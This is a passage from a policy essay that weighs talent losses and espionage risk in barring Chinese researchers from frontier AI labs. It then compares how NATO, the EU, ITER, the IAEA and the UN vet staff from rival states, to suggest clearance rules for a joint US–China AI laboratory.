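Two earlier cases from Apple's self-driving car project also involved engineers changing jobs. Xiaolang Zhang pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets before a planned move to a Chinese carmaker. Prosecutors charged Weibao Wang in 2023; he had flown to China on the night agents searched his home. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) places insider theft within Beijing's "elaborate espionage ecosystem." The report may be right about the incentives, since China rewards people who bring technology home, but the Ding ruling shows how hard it can be to prove that the state had a part in any one theft. The weeks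 before an employee resigns may deserve more of an employer's attention than the employee's citizenship.

### Nationality as a signal

The Initiative's figures at first make Chinese origin look like a strong signal, because about 88 percent of the people in the database were of Chinese heritage, compared with less than 2 percent of the American population. Ellis attributes this to Beijing's intelligence services and recruitment programmes, which seek out people of Chinese descent, whatever their citizenship. He compares the Initiative to investigations of the Irish Republican Army, which probably involved many Irish Americans.

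Beijing's preferences surely explain some of the difference. But the Justice Department chose cases for their connection to China, and an equally vigorous campaign against Russian theft would have produced many Russian defendants. Closer scrutiny of Chinese scientists' paperwork would also have turned up more omissions. Some of the accused were hackers in China who never sought a job in an American laboratory. The cases therefore don't show how much of the difference is due to Beijing's recruiting and how much to the FBI's choice of suspects.

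The 88 percent can't be read as the chance that a Chinese scientist is a thief. About five million people of Chinese descent live in the United States. If all 130 defendants had lived there and been guilty, and investigators had missed nine offenders for each one they charged, the total would be 1,300, or about one person in 3,800. This isn't an estimate for applicants to a frontier laboratory, who would include a higher proportion of spies than the country as a whole.

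The database also counts defendants by heritage, whereas the American bans are based on citizenship. Chen and Lieber were American citizens and Hu was Canadian, so the ban now in force at the nuclear weapons laboratories would not have kept any of them out. It would not have stopped the gravest betrayals on the department's list either. Those cases involved five former employees of the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department, listed for dealings with Chinese intelligence. All five were American citizens, and three had no Chinese ancestry. As with Herbig's figures, this doesn't show that Americans are more likely to spy, because hardly any non-citizens had the same access.

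A supporter of exclusion can argue that the Initiative caught only the careless, since undetected spies are never prosecuted. The failed prosecutions can't settle the matter either, because a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a laboratory may turn someone away on suspicion. But Hu's lawyer could question the FBI agent under oath, and a scientist rejected by a security office on the same agent's word could not have done that.

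## What exclusion costs in talent

Even if nationality is weak evidence that an engineer is a spy, a ban on Chinese staff might be worthwhile if the laboratory lost almost nothing by it. A popular laboratory could turn away everyone from China and still fill its posts with people nearly as good. Whether this would work in frontier AI depends on how many of the best researchers come from China and what they do if the laboratory rejects them.

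### Where leading researchers trained and work

The standard figures come from NeurIPS, an AI conference that accepts roughly a quarter of the papers it receives. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the now-closed think tank MacroPolo, compares authors at the 2019 and 2022 conferences. It records where each author worked and where they took their first degree, which serves as a rough guide to national origin. The Economist later applied the same method to 600 random papers from the December 2025 conference, which had almost 4,000 authors between them.

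| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 50% |
| At an American institution | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| At a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |
| Of those at American institutions, share with a Chinese first degree | 27% | 38% | about 35% |

The 38 percent in the last row is from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. By 2025, the authors at American institutions were about as likely to have a first degree from China as from the United States.

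The American share fell from 59 to 42 percent while the conference nearly doubled in size, from 1,428 accepted papers in 2019 to 2,671 in 2022. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, the number at American institutions grew by about a third and the number at Chinese institutions grew nearly fivefold. The falling share doesn't by itself show that researchers left the United States, though the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025) reports that Diana Gehlhaus of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, cited it as a sign that the country was already losing top researchers.

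Counts of NeurIPS papers may also overstate China's share of AI talent. The Economist points out that Chinese scientists often need conference papers for promotion, while much of America's best talent works at secretive companies. Evidence from inside those companies is patchy. According to a leaked list, half the researchers in Meta's superintelligence laboratory in 2025 were from China. Of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, only 15 percent had a degree from a Chinese institution, though the 483 included designers, marketers and managers.

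None of these figures records citizenship. Someone who graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2005 may well be an American by now, and a green card alone would exempt her from the ban at the weapons laboratories. Under a ban with that exemption, a laboratory would lose fewer of its established researchers than the table suggests. The ban would mainly affect recent arrivals, including many new graduates. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that non-citizens, from all countries, earned nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates in the United States.

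Just Security cites a higher figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET): roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also covers every country, so it is a better guide to the talent lost by excluding all foreigners, as the Commerce Department's June 2026 order did, than by excluding only Chinese citizens.

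### How many stay in America

Chinese researchers who reached the United States before the China Initiative have mostly stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) follows the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. Because the sample is small, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent. The result is consistent with an earlier finding in CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I* that nine in ten Chinese citizens who finished American AI doctorates through 2018 stayed for at least five years.

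Other published figures are very different. Just Security cites MacroPolo for the finding that 72 percent of AI researchers educated in China now work in the United States. The same number appears in *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a web page labelled version 3.0, which also claims that only 11 percent remain in China. But MacroPolo announced when it closed that its site would carry no new work, and the page contradicts MacroPolo's original data. It gives the share who remained in China in 2019 as 16 percent, when the original figure was 37 percent. It also counts only 4,622 authors for about 9,000 accepted papers, though The Economist found almost that many on 600 papers. These figures are best ignored, because they make China look unable to keep its researchers when about two-thirds now stay.

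The outlook for newer arrivals is less certain. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had gone home rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025, according to The Economist. ICAS's *Coming Home* describes a recent survey in which Chinese science and engineering students in America were about evenly split on whether to stay. A decade earlier the stay rate was 87 percent, but that figure was for people finishing doctorates, so the drop may partly reflect a different group of students.

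### What suspicion did to research

The best-known study of the China Initiative's effect on scientists is *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a version of which appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2023. It combines data on departures with a survey that 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities answered between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more, mostly because they feared legal liability for mistakes on forms.

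The survey is good evidence that many scientists were frightened, but its percentages may be too high. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest, distributed the survey through its members and professional associations. Xie and colleagues warn that people who felt affected by the Initiative were more likely to take part, and that some may have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted. Respondents who felt unsafe also blamed anti-Asian hate and violence almost as often as government investigations.

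To measure departures, Xie and colleagues counted scientists with Chinese surnames who had first published from an American institution and later published only from China. Across all fields, they found 715 such moves in 2015, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. The number rose by 49 percent in the three years before the Initiative began and by 40 percent in the three years after. Engineering and computer science, the fields closest to AI, accounted for only 298 of the moves in 2021.

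The Initiative may have kept the numbers rising when they would otherwise have levelled off, but the counts can't show this without a comparison group, because the pandemic and better jobs in China affected the same people. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' summary of the published version, makes a stronger causal claim. It reports that departures to all countries rose by 75 percent after the Initiative began, and says the Initiative sped them up. I would give more weight to the survey's evidence of fear than to that claim.

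*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studies how the National Institutes of Health (NIH) investigations that began in 2018 into undisclosed foreign funding affected scientists' output. It compares two groups of life scientists in the United States: 35,140 who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had worked with people in other foreign countries but not China. It subtracts the change in the second group's output from the change in the first's, which removes anything that affected both groups equally.

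After 2018, the scientists with Chinese collaborators published about 2 percent fewer papers in PubMed, the main medical database, than they would have if they had kept pace with the others. Citations of those papers fell by about 10 percent. The two groups had followed similar trends until the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic. Interviews with 12 scientists point to reasons that may explain the decline: two had lost NIH funding for several years, and others had become reluctant to start projects with Chinese institutions or could no longer recruit students through them.

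These results can't be attributed to the Justice Department's prosecutions alone, because the NIH inquiries and the Initiative began in the same year and frightened many of the same people. Citations may also have fallen partly because others avoided citing the work, rather than because it got worse. But Jia and colleagues estimate that fewer than a third of the affected group were of Asian heritage, so suspicion of China also reduced the output of many American scientists of other backgrounds.

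*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used public CVs to compare ethnically Chinese students with others. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to start an American doctorate, and those who did became 4 percent less likely to stay afterwards. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. The pattern extended to ethnically Chinese students who were not from China, so improvements in China's universities can't fully explain it. It also began before the China Initiative, which therefore can't be the only cause.

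Students who never apply may be a laboratory's largest loss from suspicion, and the hardest to notice. A security office can count the applicants it rejects, but not the students who went to Toronto because they expected to be rejected.

### The 2025 ban and the June 2026 order

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how the ban at the nuclear weapons laboratories affected hiring or departures. The senators' figures for fiscal 2025, which IANS reported, don't help much because they cover all the national laboratories and the fiscal year was already half over when the ban took effect.

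No figures seem to have been published on whether the Commerce Department's order changed hiring or led people to leave Anthropic. The order lasted less than three weeks, and AI companies don't publish how many foreigners they employ, so outsiders would notice only a large effect. Political pressure has visibly affected student recruitment. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to China, according to The Economist.

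### Why the loss might be tolerable

Barring Chinese researchers loses a facility little talent if they weren't going to apply. The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the careers of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could establish, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, so American institutions would not have lost them under any hiring policy.

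Other researchers on DeepSeek's papers had trained in the United States. The 80 with some American affiliation were the most cited in the group, and most are now in China. The Hoover Institution reports that even among the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States, most returned to China. These figures are limited evidence of how many researchers leave, because anyone who stayed at an American company would not be writing DeepSeek's papers. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is a better guide because it began with researchers who were in America.

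But a few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten who left was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education, in *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), that her strategic worry was the tacit knowledge that researchers take with them, such as a sense of which questions are worth asking.

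*Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2024) suggests that the return of Chinese researchers to China may hurt the United States less than many people imagine. If so, the United States loses less than it seems when these researchers leave, but there is also less reason to fear that they will take valuable knowledge home. Supporters of exclusion who rely on the first point would also have to accept the second.

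The loss of talent also depends on how quickly ability falls off near the top. Suppose a laboratory wants the 100 best people on a ranked list, and 35 percent of those at every level are ineligible Chinese citizens. It would lose about 35 of its first choices and have to go down to roughly the 154th name to fill its posts. If number 154 is nearly as good as number 100, the laboratory gains some secrecy with little loss of talent. But if a handful of people make most of the important discoveries, it will be missing about a third of those people, and some may be working for the rival.

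If AI systems do more of the research and a laboratory needs 50 people instead of 500, it will find it easier to do without Chinese citizens. But if those 50 mainly decide what the systems should investigate, their judgement will matter more, and judgement is the kind of knowledge Lee has in mind. Each of them would probably also see more of the project, so a spy among them could do more damage. It is too early to tell which of these effects will be largest.

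### When scientists are part of the bargain

Chinese engineers would be part of what China contributes to a joint laboratory, along with its money and chips, whereas an American company can treat a Chinese engineer as one applicant among many. Two-thirds of leading Chinese-trained researchers now stay in China. An American company would struggle to hire most of them, but a joint laboratory could recruit from this group. Excluding Chinese staff would remove one of the main reasons for having China as a partner.

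Access to researchers can also give countries a reason to keep to an agreement. At the National Academies workshop, Norbert Holtkamp of the Hoover Institution proposed that countries agree on common research security rules and how to enforce them. In return, members would get quick approval for joint work and access to one another's researchers, facilities and data. He compared this to nuclear non-proliferation agreements, in which states accept restrictions and receive technology and expertise. Anna Puglisi, who argued at the Senate hearing against shutting out Chinese scientists, helped develop the idea.

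Holtkamp wants to limit membership to countries with shared values, which would leave China out. Access might still give a rival a reason to follow the rules, as long as the rival valued it and expected to lose it for breaking them. If the United States kept Chinese scientists out from the start, China would have less to lose by cheating.

Beijing might be reluctant to send its engineers anyway. If they moved to a laboratory in California and stayed in America at the rate that Sheehan and Zhuang found, China would lose most of them to its rival. It might want part of the laboratory to be in China, or a guarantee that its staff would come home.

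## Who does the clearing when several states share an institution

If Beijing let the engineer go to California, somebody would still have to decide which of the laboratory's secrets she could see. She would have almost no chance of getting an American clearance, and China would hardly let American officials alone vet its citizens. In NATO and the European Union, by contrast, each member state clears its own citizens and the other members accept the result.

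### How NATO and the European Union do it

Under a 1997 agreement among the NATO allies, each government must ensure that its nationals have a clearance before they start work that requires information classified Confidential or above. NATO's security policy sets minimum standards and leaves the investigations to a national security authority in each country. If a Portuguese officer joins the headquarters in Brussels, Portuguese officials investigate his background and certify the highest level of information he may see. If Portugal withdraws the clearance, he loses his access. NATO's security office inspects how members apply the standards but doesn't repeat their investigations. The United States relied on much the same arrangement when it accepted Britain's assurance about Klaus Fuchs.

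The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2013), amended in 2014, sets out the EU's procedure. If a Dutch official in the Council's secretariat needs to read Top Secret files, the secretariat sends her questionnaire to the Dutch authorities. They investigate at least the past ten years of her life, or seven if they also hold interviews, looking at her finances, education, jobs and any military service. For Secret and Confidential files, five years are enough. If she has been living in France, the Dutch authorities ask the French for help.

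The Dutch then report the outcome to Brussels on a standard form. The secretariat may authorise her access, until a fixed date, only if the Dutch assure it that "nothing adverse is known" that would call her loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability into question. If they don't, she can ask for a hearing, and the secretariat can ask the Dutch for whatever explanation their law allows. If the Dutch stand by the outcome, the secretariat must refuse her access.

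Either side can end her access later. If the secretariat learns that she is a risk, it tells the Dutch and may suspend her at once. If the Dutch withdraw their assurance and confirm the adverse information, the secretariat must bar her from the files and from any post where she might endanger security. The Dutch also review a Top Secret clearance at least every five years, and a lower one at least every ten.

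### What the rule assumes

Having each member state vet its own nationals for EU posts is efficient. Dutch investigators speak a Dutch official's language and can search Dutch police records, so they can do the work better than anyone in Brussels. The other members can rely on the result because the EU's files also hold Dutch secrets, and the Netherlands would suffer if a spy read them. The rule depends on every member's security service wanting to keep the secrets.

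That assumption sometimes fails even among allies. Herman Simm spied for Russia while running Estonia's national security authority, which issued clearances and looked after NATO documents. He was arrested in Estonia in 2008 and sentenced to twelve and a half years in prison. In October 2025 several European news organisations reported that Hungarian intelligence officers posing as diplomats had tried, in the previous decade, to recruit Hungarians working for EU institutions as informants. If the reports are right, the state trying to recruit these officials was the same one that had vouched for them.

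In a laboratory shared with China, the conflict of interest would be permanent, because the Chinese state would be vouching for the engineer while the other owners worried mainly that she worked for it. Beijing could truthfully report that it knew nothing adverse about her even if she were one of its agents, because it would not consider that adverse. The EU's criteria would give different results depending on who applied them. Investigators ask whether a candidate has associated with foreign intelligence services that threaten the Union, and treat a non-EU nationality as a possible source of pressure. Chinese investigators using the same list would look for friends in the American government, and wouldn't count the engineer's contacts with China's own security ministry against her.

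In the invented case from the discussion of screening, the home state, China, nominated 500 candidates, of whom 250 were agents. Clearance by China would remove none of the agents and could increase their share. If China refused to clear a tenth of the honest candidates because it doubted their obedience, agents would make up 53 percent of those left instead of 50.

China's vetting would still be useful to the other owners, since China wouldn't want the model to reach third countries either. An owner could reasonably treat a Chinese refusal as a warning, though the candidate might only have angered an official, and give little weight to a Chinese approval.

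The power to withdraw a clearance would be more dangerous. A Dutch official who loses her clearance can appeal under Dutch law and separately challenge the secretariat's decision. If China could end an engineer's career in California by withdrawing an assurance, it would have another way to pressure her, besides any threat to her parents.

### How ITER hires

Institutions with rival states as members mostly avoid this difficulty by holding few secrets. The ITER fusion project in southern France has seven members: China, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. According to ITER Organization's *2025 Report on Human Resources* (2026), the project employed 1,092 people at the end of 2025, including 103 Russians, 100 Chinese and 42 Americans.

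At ITER, the home state gets the first say in hiring. Each member contributes to the project through its Domestic Agency. ITER Organization's *Recruitment process* explains that a Chinese engineer applies on ITER's website, but China's agency handles her application and may choose whether to nominate her. A selection board of four or five people considers only the nominated applicants and interviews some of them by video for 40 to 50 minutes. The Director-General makes the final choice. In 2025, ITER took on 58 newcomers from 3,386 nominated applications.

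Nomination gives the Chinese government a veto over every Chinese applicant, and it doesn't have to give the other members a reason. Nomination isn't a security clearance, though, and the published procedure includes no search of intelligence records. The board can reject Beijing's nominees but can't interview anyone Beijing has held back. It still has many applicants to choose from for each post.

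Once staff are hired, ITER's founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), forbids them to seek or receive instructions from any government and forbids members to try to influence them. The Director-General must appoint people for their qualifications, while also spreading posts among the members in relation to their contributions. Appointments last up to five years.

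The treaty also allows members to second staff, but only five of the 1,092 were on secondment at the end of 2025. Another 219 people worked at ITER as project associates under agreements with their home institutes, including 152 from India, 16 from Russia and 15 from China. These associates are not ITER staff, and a home institute can expect more obedience from its own employee than from someone it has only nominated.

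### Russian staff at ITER after 2022

CERN let its agreements with Russian institutes lapse after the invasion of Ukraine, but ITER kept its Russian staff and hired more, according to its figures up to 2024 (ITER Organization, 2025).

| Staff at the end of | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 59 | 89 | 49 |
| 2021 | 68 | 88 | 46 |
| 2022 | 77 | 87 | 36 |
| 2023 | 87 | 96 | 42 |
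| 2024 | 93 | 97 | 41 |
| 2025 | 103 | 100 | 42 |

The number of Russian staff has grown by about half since the end of 2021, and fewer than 2 percent of them left in 2025, compared with 5.5 percent of all staff. Some of the growth was catching up, since Russia has a 9.1 percent share in the project and has only recently reached a matching share of the staff, now 9.4 percent. The United States still has far fewer staff than its share in the project would suggest.

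Other members could not easily have removed Russia from ITER. The White House decided in June 2022 to wind down research with Russian government institutions, but it had no authority to do so at ITER, as Ambrose reported. The project's rules do not allow members to expel one another, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. The Ukrainian news site European Pravda, in *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026), finds this alarming and complains that Russia has strengthened its role as a supplier of critical components.

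Officials from Moscow can also still meet the Russian staff. ITER Organization's *Member visit* (2026) records that the Russian science minister, Valery Falkov, toured the site in July 2026 with a delegation of 20 people and met Russian employees. The delegation included the director of the Dubna institute, which Ukraine had sanctioned the year before. A day earlier, visitors from the Kurchatov Institute, where the Soviet atomic bomb programme began, had discussed a new agreement that might include joint training in running fusion machines. Such visits are routine in an international project, and the treaty permits them. They also give a government regular, legitimate contact with employees who are supposed to take no instructions from it.

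### Sensitive technology at ITER

France, as host state, has a say in security at the ITER site because ITER must follow French law on nuclear safety and protection against malicious acts. ITER also limits access internally. A vacancy notice for an administrative assistant, reposted as UNcareer's *ITER Council and Protocol Assistant IO3333*, lists duties that include looking after restricted and export-controlled documents, requesting site passes for visitors and submitting access requests under internal rules.

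Dividing the manufacturing among members probably protects more technology than these passes do. Members pay for much of the project by delivering finished components and, as on the Space Station, don't have to show each other how they made them. The treaty also doesn't require members to break their own export laws.

The project's own discoveries get much less protection. Members share this information on equal terms, and ITER must publish its scientific results after allowing time to obtain patents or similar protection. Its Council must agree unanimously on the project's non-proliferation policy and on any proposal to add something the project produces to international export control lists. Russia and China can therefore each veto ITER's own response to a dangerous discovery, though other governments can still tighten their national controls.

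ITER is encouraging evidence that citizens of rival states can work together through a war, at least when the work is mostly open. It is a poor test of how to clear them, because almost everything the staff produce together belongs to all their governments. A joint AI laboratory could treat its training methods the same way, but not its model weights if any owner wanted to keep them from the others or from the public.

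### Inspectors whom a state can refuse

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more secrets to protect. Its inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and in doing so they learn how enrichment plants are laid out and how well they are guarded. The inspectors come from many countries, including rivals of the states they inspect.

The agency's statute forbids staff to take instructions from governments or to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information learned at work. Under the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it, the agency must also have a system for protecting such information, including conditions of employment and procedures for suspected breaches. None of these rules involves a clearance from the inspected state. If a South Korean inspector sold a Brazilian company's secrets, the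 agency could dismiss him, but too late to protect the company.

States therefore also have the right to refuse inspectors. Under the standard inspection agreement, the agency gives a state the name, nationality and qualifications of each inspector it proposes to send, and the state has 30 days to accept or object. The state can also object to an inspector it has already accepted. It needs no evidence against the person it rejects, and the agency must propose someone else. Under the Additional Protocol, a state that does not reply within three months is treated as having accepted the inspector.

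This lets a government keep out someone it suspects without revealing how it came to suspect them, which most clearance systems can't do. It is also easy to abuse. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, who made up about a third of the agency's most experienced core group for Iran, according to the agency's head, Rafael Grossi. Iran's agreement gave it the right to do this, and experience seems to have been one thing the excluded inspectors had in common.

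The agreement contains a weak remedy for this. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the agency's Board of Governors, which can put pressure on a state but can't make it admit a particular person. Refusals could do more damage in an AI laboratory, because the researcher a rival most wants to exclude may be impossible to replace, whereas one inspector can often stand in for another.

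### American loyalty checks at the United Nations

The United Nations has the longest record of employing staff from rival states together. Article 100 of its Charter forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and bars member states from trying to influence them. ITER's treaty uses almost the same words. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff, putting efficiency, competence and integrity first, with due regard for recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible. Neither article provides for security checks.

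The United States, which hosts the UN, was the first government to insist on vetting its own nationals on the staff. In 1952 a US Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury in New York looked for communists among the UN's American staff. Trygve Lie, the Secretary-General, dismissed a number of Americans who had refused to answer their questions. In January 1953 Harry Truman ordered investigations of Americans who worked for the UN or wanted to, and directed that the results go to the Secretary-General. That June, Dwight Eisenhower added a loyalty board to judge whether there was reasonable doubt about a person's loyalty to the United States.

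Formally, the board only gave advice, and the Secretary-General could still hire whomever he liked. In practice, an adverse finding was hard to ignore because the United States was the UN's largest contributor. The board also examined how American staff felt about the US government, a question that Article 100 of the Charter had tried to make irrelevant by requiring staff to serve only the UN at work.

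Some of the dismissed staff appealed, and in 1953 the UN's administrative tribunal found in favour of 11 of them. The next year the International Court of Justice advised that the General Assembly had no right to refuse to pay their compensation. UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, lost similar cases after it declined to renew the contracts of Americans who would not appear before the loyalty board. The checks still continued until 1986, when a federal court in Pennsylvania held the programme unconstitutional.

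American staff could turn to courts both at the UN and at home. This was little comfort to people who had spent years out of work, but the courts eventually restrained the US government. Chinese employees of a joint laboratory could appeal to an international tribunal if the treaty created one, but a Chinese court would be much less likely to overrule the security services.

### Soviet staff and the Yakimetz case

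The Soviet Union chose which of its citizens to nominate for UN posts, so it didn't need a loyalty board. It normally sent them on secondment for a fixed term, took back part of their salaries and expected them to come home afterwards. They were international civil servants under the Charter, but their next jobs and their families' housing depended on the Soviet government.

In May 1985 the US Senate's intelligence committee published a report on the Soviet presence in the UN Secretariat. American intelligence agencies estimated that about a quarter of the Soviet staff there were intelligence officers, and believed that many of the others helped when asked. The estimate came from the Soviet Union's main adversary and outsiders could not check it, but it is consistent with several arrests. In 1978 the FBI caught two Soviet employees of the Secretariat buying secrets about anti-submarine warfare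 from a navy officer working with the bureau. In 1986 it caught another, the physicist Gennady Zakharov, paying for documents about jet engines.

All three used the UN to live in New York, near Americans worth recruiting, and were not after the organisation's own secrets.

The Senate's figure is the closest thing to a real base rate for staff nominated by a rival state. If a quarter of nominees were agents, and investigators were as good as in the invented case, about 7 percent of the people they cleared would still be agents, compared with 18 percent if half the nominees were. The Senate's figure is only a rough guide to China today, which might be more careful with a laboratory it partly owned than the Soviet Union was with the UN.

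Vladimir Yakimetz was a Soviet official on secondment to the UN Secretariat, under a contract that ran until the end of 1983. In February that year he applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from his Soviet government post. The UN barred him from entering its headquarters and later let his contract expire, although his supervisors thought highly of him and supported giving him a permanent appointment.

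Yakimetz argued that the General Assembly had promised staff with five years of good service every reasonable consideration for a permanent post. The tribunal ruled against him in 1984, reasoning that secondment was a three-party agreement, so the UN could not turn it into an ordinary appointment without the Soviet government's consent. In 1987 the International Court of Justice declined to overturn the ruling, though three judges dissented on whether the tribunal had misread the Charter.

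The tribunal's decision was defensible under contract law, since the Soviet government had seconded Yakimetz to the UN and wanted him back, but the result was perverse as security policy. Yakimetz lost his job after putting himself beyond his government's control, as Article 100 requires of international officials, while a Soviet colleague who stayed loyal to the KGB could expect to serve out the contract.

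A joint laboratory could refuse secondment and employ the engineer directly, as ITER does with most of its staff. She would then need no outside consent to renew her contract, but the Chinese government could still put pressure on her through her passport and her relatives in Chengdu.

### The detention of Interpol's president

Employing staff directly doesn't protect them when they go home. Meng Hongwei was a vice-minister of public security in China when the member countries of Interpol, the international police organisation, elected him its president in 2016. The post is part-time, and he kept his job in Beijing. Interpol's constitution required him to act for the organisation rather than for his country.

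In September 2018 Meng Hongwei, the president of Interpol, flew from France to China and disappeared. His wife reported him missing to the French police in early October. A few days later Interpol received his resignation, effective immediately, and China announced that it was investigating him for bribery. In January 2020 a court in Tianjin sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison. His wife, who was granted asylum in France, says the charges were political.

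Meng may have taken bribes. Senior Chinese officials often do, and the court said that he had confessed. But Interpol had no way to find out, and it accepted his resignation without being able to contact him. If China will detain the president of an organisation with almost 200 member countries, a research engineer who visits her parents in China can't count on her employer to get her back. Even a well-drafted treaty would protect her mainly while she was outside China.

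The case is also a reason not to treat every home-state intervention as espionage. Beijing detained Meng, then Interpol's president, in a domestic investigation that may have had nothing to do with the organisation. Nothing public suggests that he was detained over something he did, or refused to do, at Interpol.

### When the inspectors worked for Washington

China would have its own reasons for suspicion. The Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and kept paying them. Iraq repeatedly accused the inspectors of spying for the United States.

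Iraq's accusation that the inspectors were spying was partly true, although Iraq was also hiding things from them. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to listen to Iraqi communications, including those of Saddam Hussein's guards. The Washington Post reported that American agents working on the commission's remote monitoring system had hidden eavesdropping equipment in it without the commission's knowledge. Rolf Ekéus, who ran UNSCOM until 1997, later said that the United States and other countries had pressed for information outside UNSCOM's mandate, such as Saddam's movements.

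UNSCOM needed help from intelligence services because Iraq moved weapons documents around to keep them from inspectors. After accepting that help, the commission could not easily tell whom its technicians were working for. The inspectors left Iraq just before the United States and Britain bombed it in December 1998, and the commission never went back.

The Security Council replaced it a year later with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees, paid from Iraqi oil revenue rather than by their own governments. This removed the easiest way for a government to place its own people, though an intelligence service could still recruit someone with a UN contract. Hans Blix, who led the commission, accepted tips from intelligence services but insisted that information should not flow back to them.

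If the laboratory were in California, Chinese officials would have to assume that American intelligence had people among the staff, building contractors and server technicians. They would want to vet Americans for the same reason that Americans would want to vet the engineer. The host also has advantages over a visiting state, since it can tap the local telephone network and its officers don't need visas to work there.

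### Choosing who clears the staff

The states that own the institution could let each candidate's home state, the host state or a joint board decide whom to clear, or they could let each owner veto any candidate.

| Who decides | What it would catch | Main weakness | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home state | Criminals and other countries' agents | Passes its own agents and can punish staff who disobey | NATO and the EU; nominations at ITER |
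| Host state | Agents of the visiting states | Passes its own agents and can exclude people for unrelated reasons | Visas and export licences |
| Joint board | Whatever its members are willing to share | Members keep their best evidence to themselves | URENCO's committee, for classification rather than staff |
| Mutual veto | Anyone whom an owner suspects | Retaliation, and the loss of honest staff | Refusal of IAEA inspectors |

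If the treaty didn't mention clearance, the host state would decide it. The United States issues the visas and export licences, so its officials could keep the engineer out whatever the laboratory wanted. At the UN, the United States gave up part of this power in a 1947 agreement not to impede the travel of officials to the headquarters, which is one reason so many Soviet intelligence officers could work there. A treaty that protected a joint laboratory's Chinese staff from arbitrary American decisions would likewise protect some of the spies among them.

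A joint board would probably have the least information to work with, although it looks fairer. Suppose that American intelligence has intercepted a message showing that a candidate reports to a Chinese officer. The American on the board can't reveal this to a Chinese colleague without risking the source, so he can only vote against her and look prejudiced. The board could handle ordinary matters well, such as false degrees, debts and past misconduct, but it would be weakest at judging whether a candidate secretly works for a rival state, which is what the owners created it to do.

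A mutual veto lets each government act on evidence that it can't show. It also excludes more honest applicants as the number of owners grows. If each owner wrongly objects to 10 percent of honest applicants, and they judge independently, two owners would reject 19 percent and nine owners, as in the founding group that Forethought proposes, would reject 61 percent. Nine owners might therefore prefer a vote. If approval took six of the nine, more than 99 percent of honest applicants would pass. An agent whose own state voted for her would need five more votes, and if each of the other eight services had an 80 percent chance of catching her, she would succeed about 1 percent of the time.

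That last figure is far too optimistic because the services would not judge independently. Most would have the same limited information from the same closed society, and several might follow the American decision. If all eight reached the same conclusion from the same information, they would miss her 20 percent of the time, just as a single service would.

With two owners, the more serious risk is retaliation. If the United States vetoed six Chinese engineers, China could veto six Americans in return, and each side could soon be blocking the people the other most wants to employ. A partial remedy, based on the IAEA's arrangements, is for the owners to refer repeated refusals to a higher body. The treaty could also give each owner a fixed number of vetoes a year, to use without giving reasons. An owner with ten vetoes and three real suspicions could still use some to retaliate, but it would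 have to keep a few in case a more worrying candidate applied.

The most promising arrangement for rivals is probably a limited veto of this kind, combined with open recruitment by the laboratory. The laboratory would choose candidates from people who had applied on their own, and check their careers and qualifications. Each owner could refuse some of the other's citizens but none of its own. Home states could still send information about their citizens, which the laboratory would treat as advice. The director could suspend anyone, from any country, whose conduct at work gave cause for alarm.

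This would not catch every agent, but no owner would have to trust another's security service, and no government could place its own representatives on the staff. China might well object to losing the power to nominate staff that it has at ITER, but it would keep much of that power because it could refuse to let the engineer leave the country.

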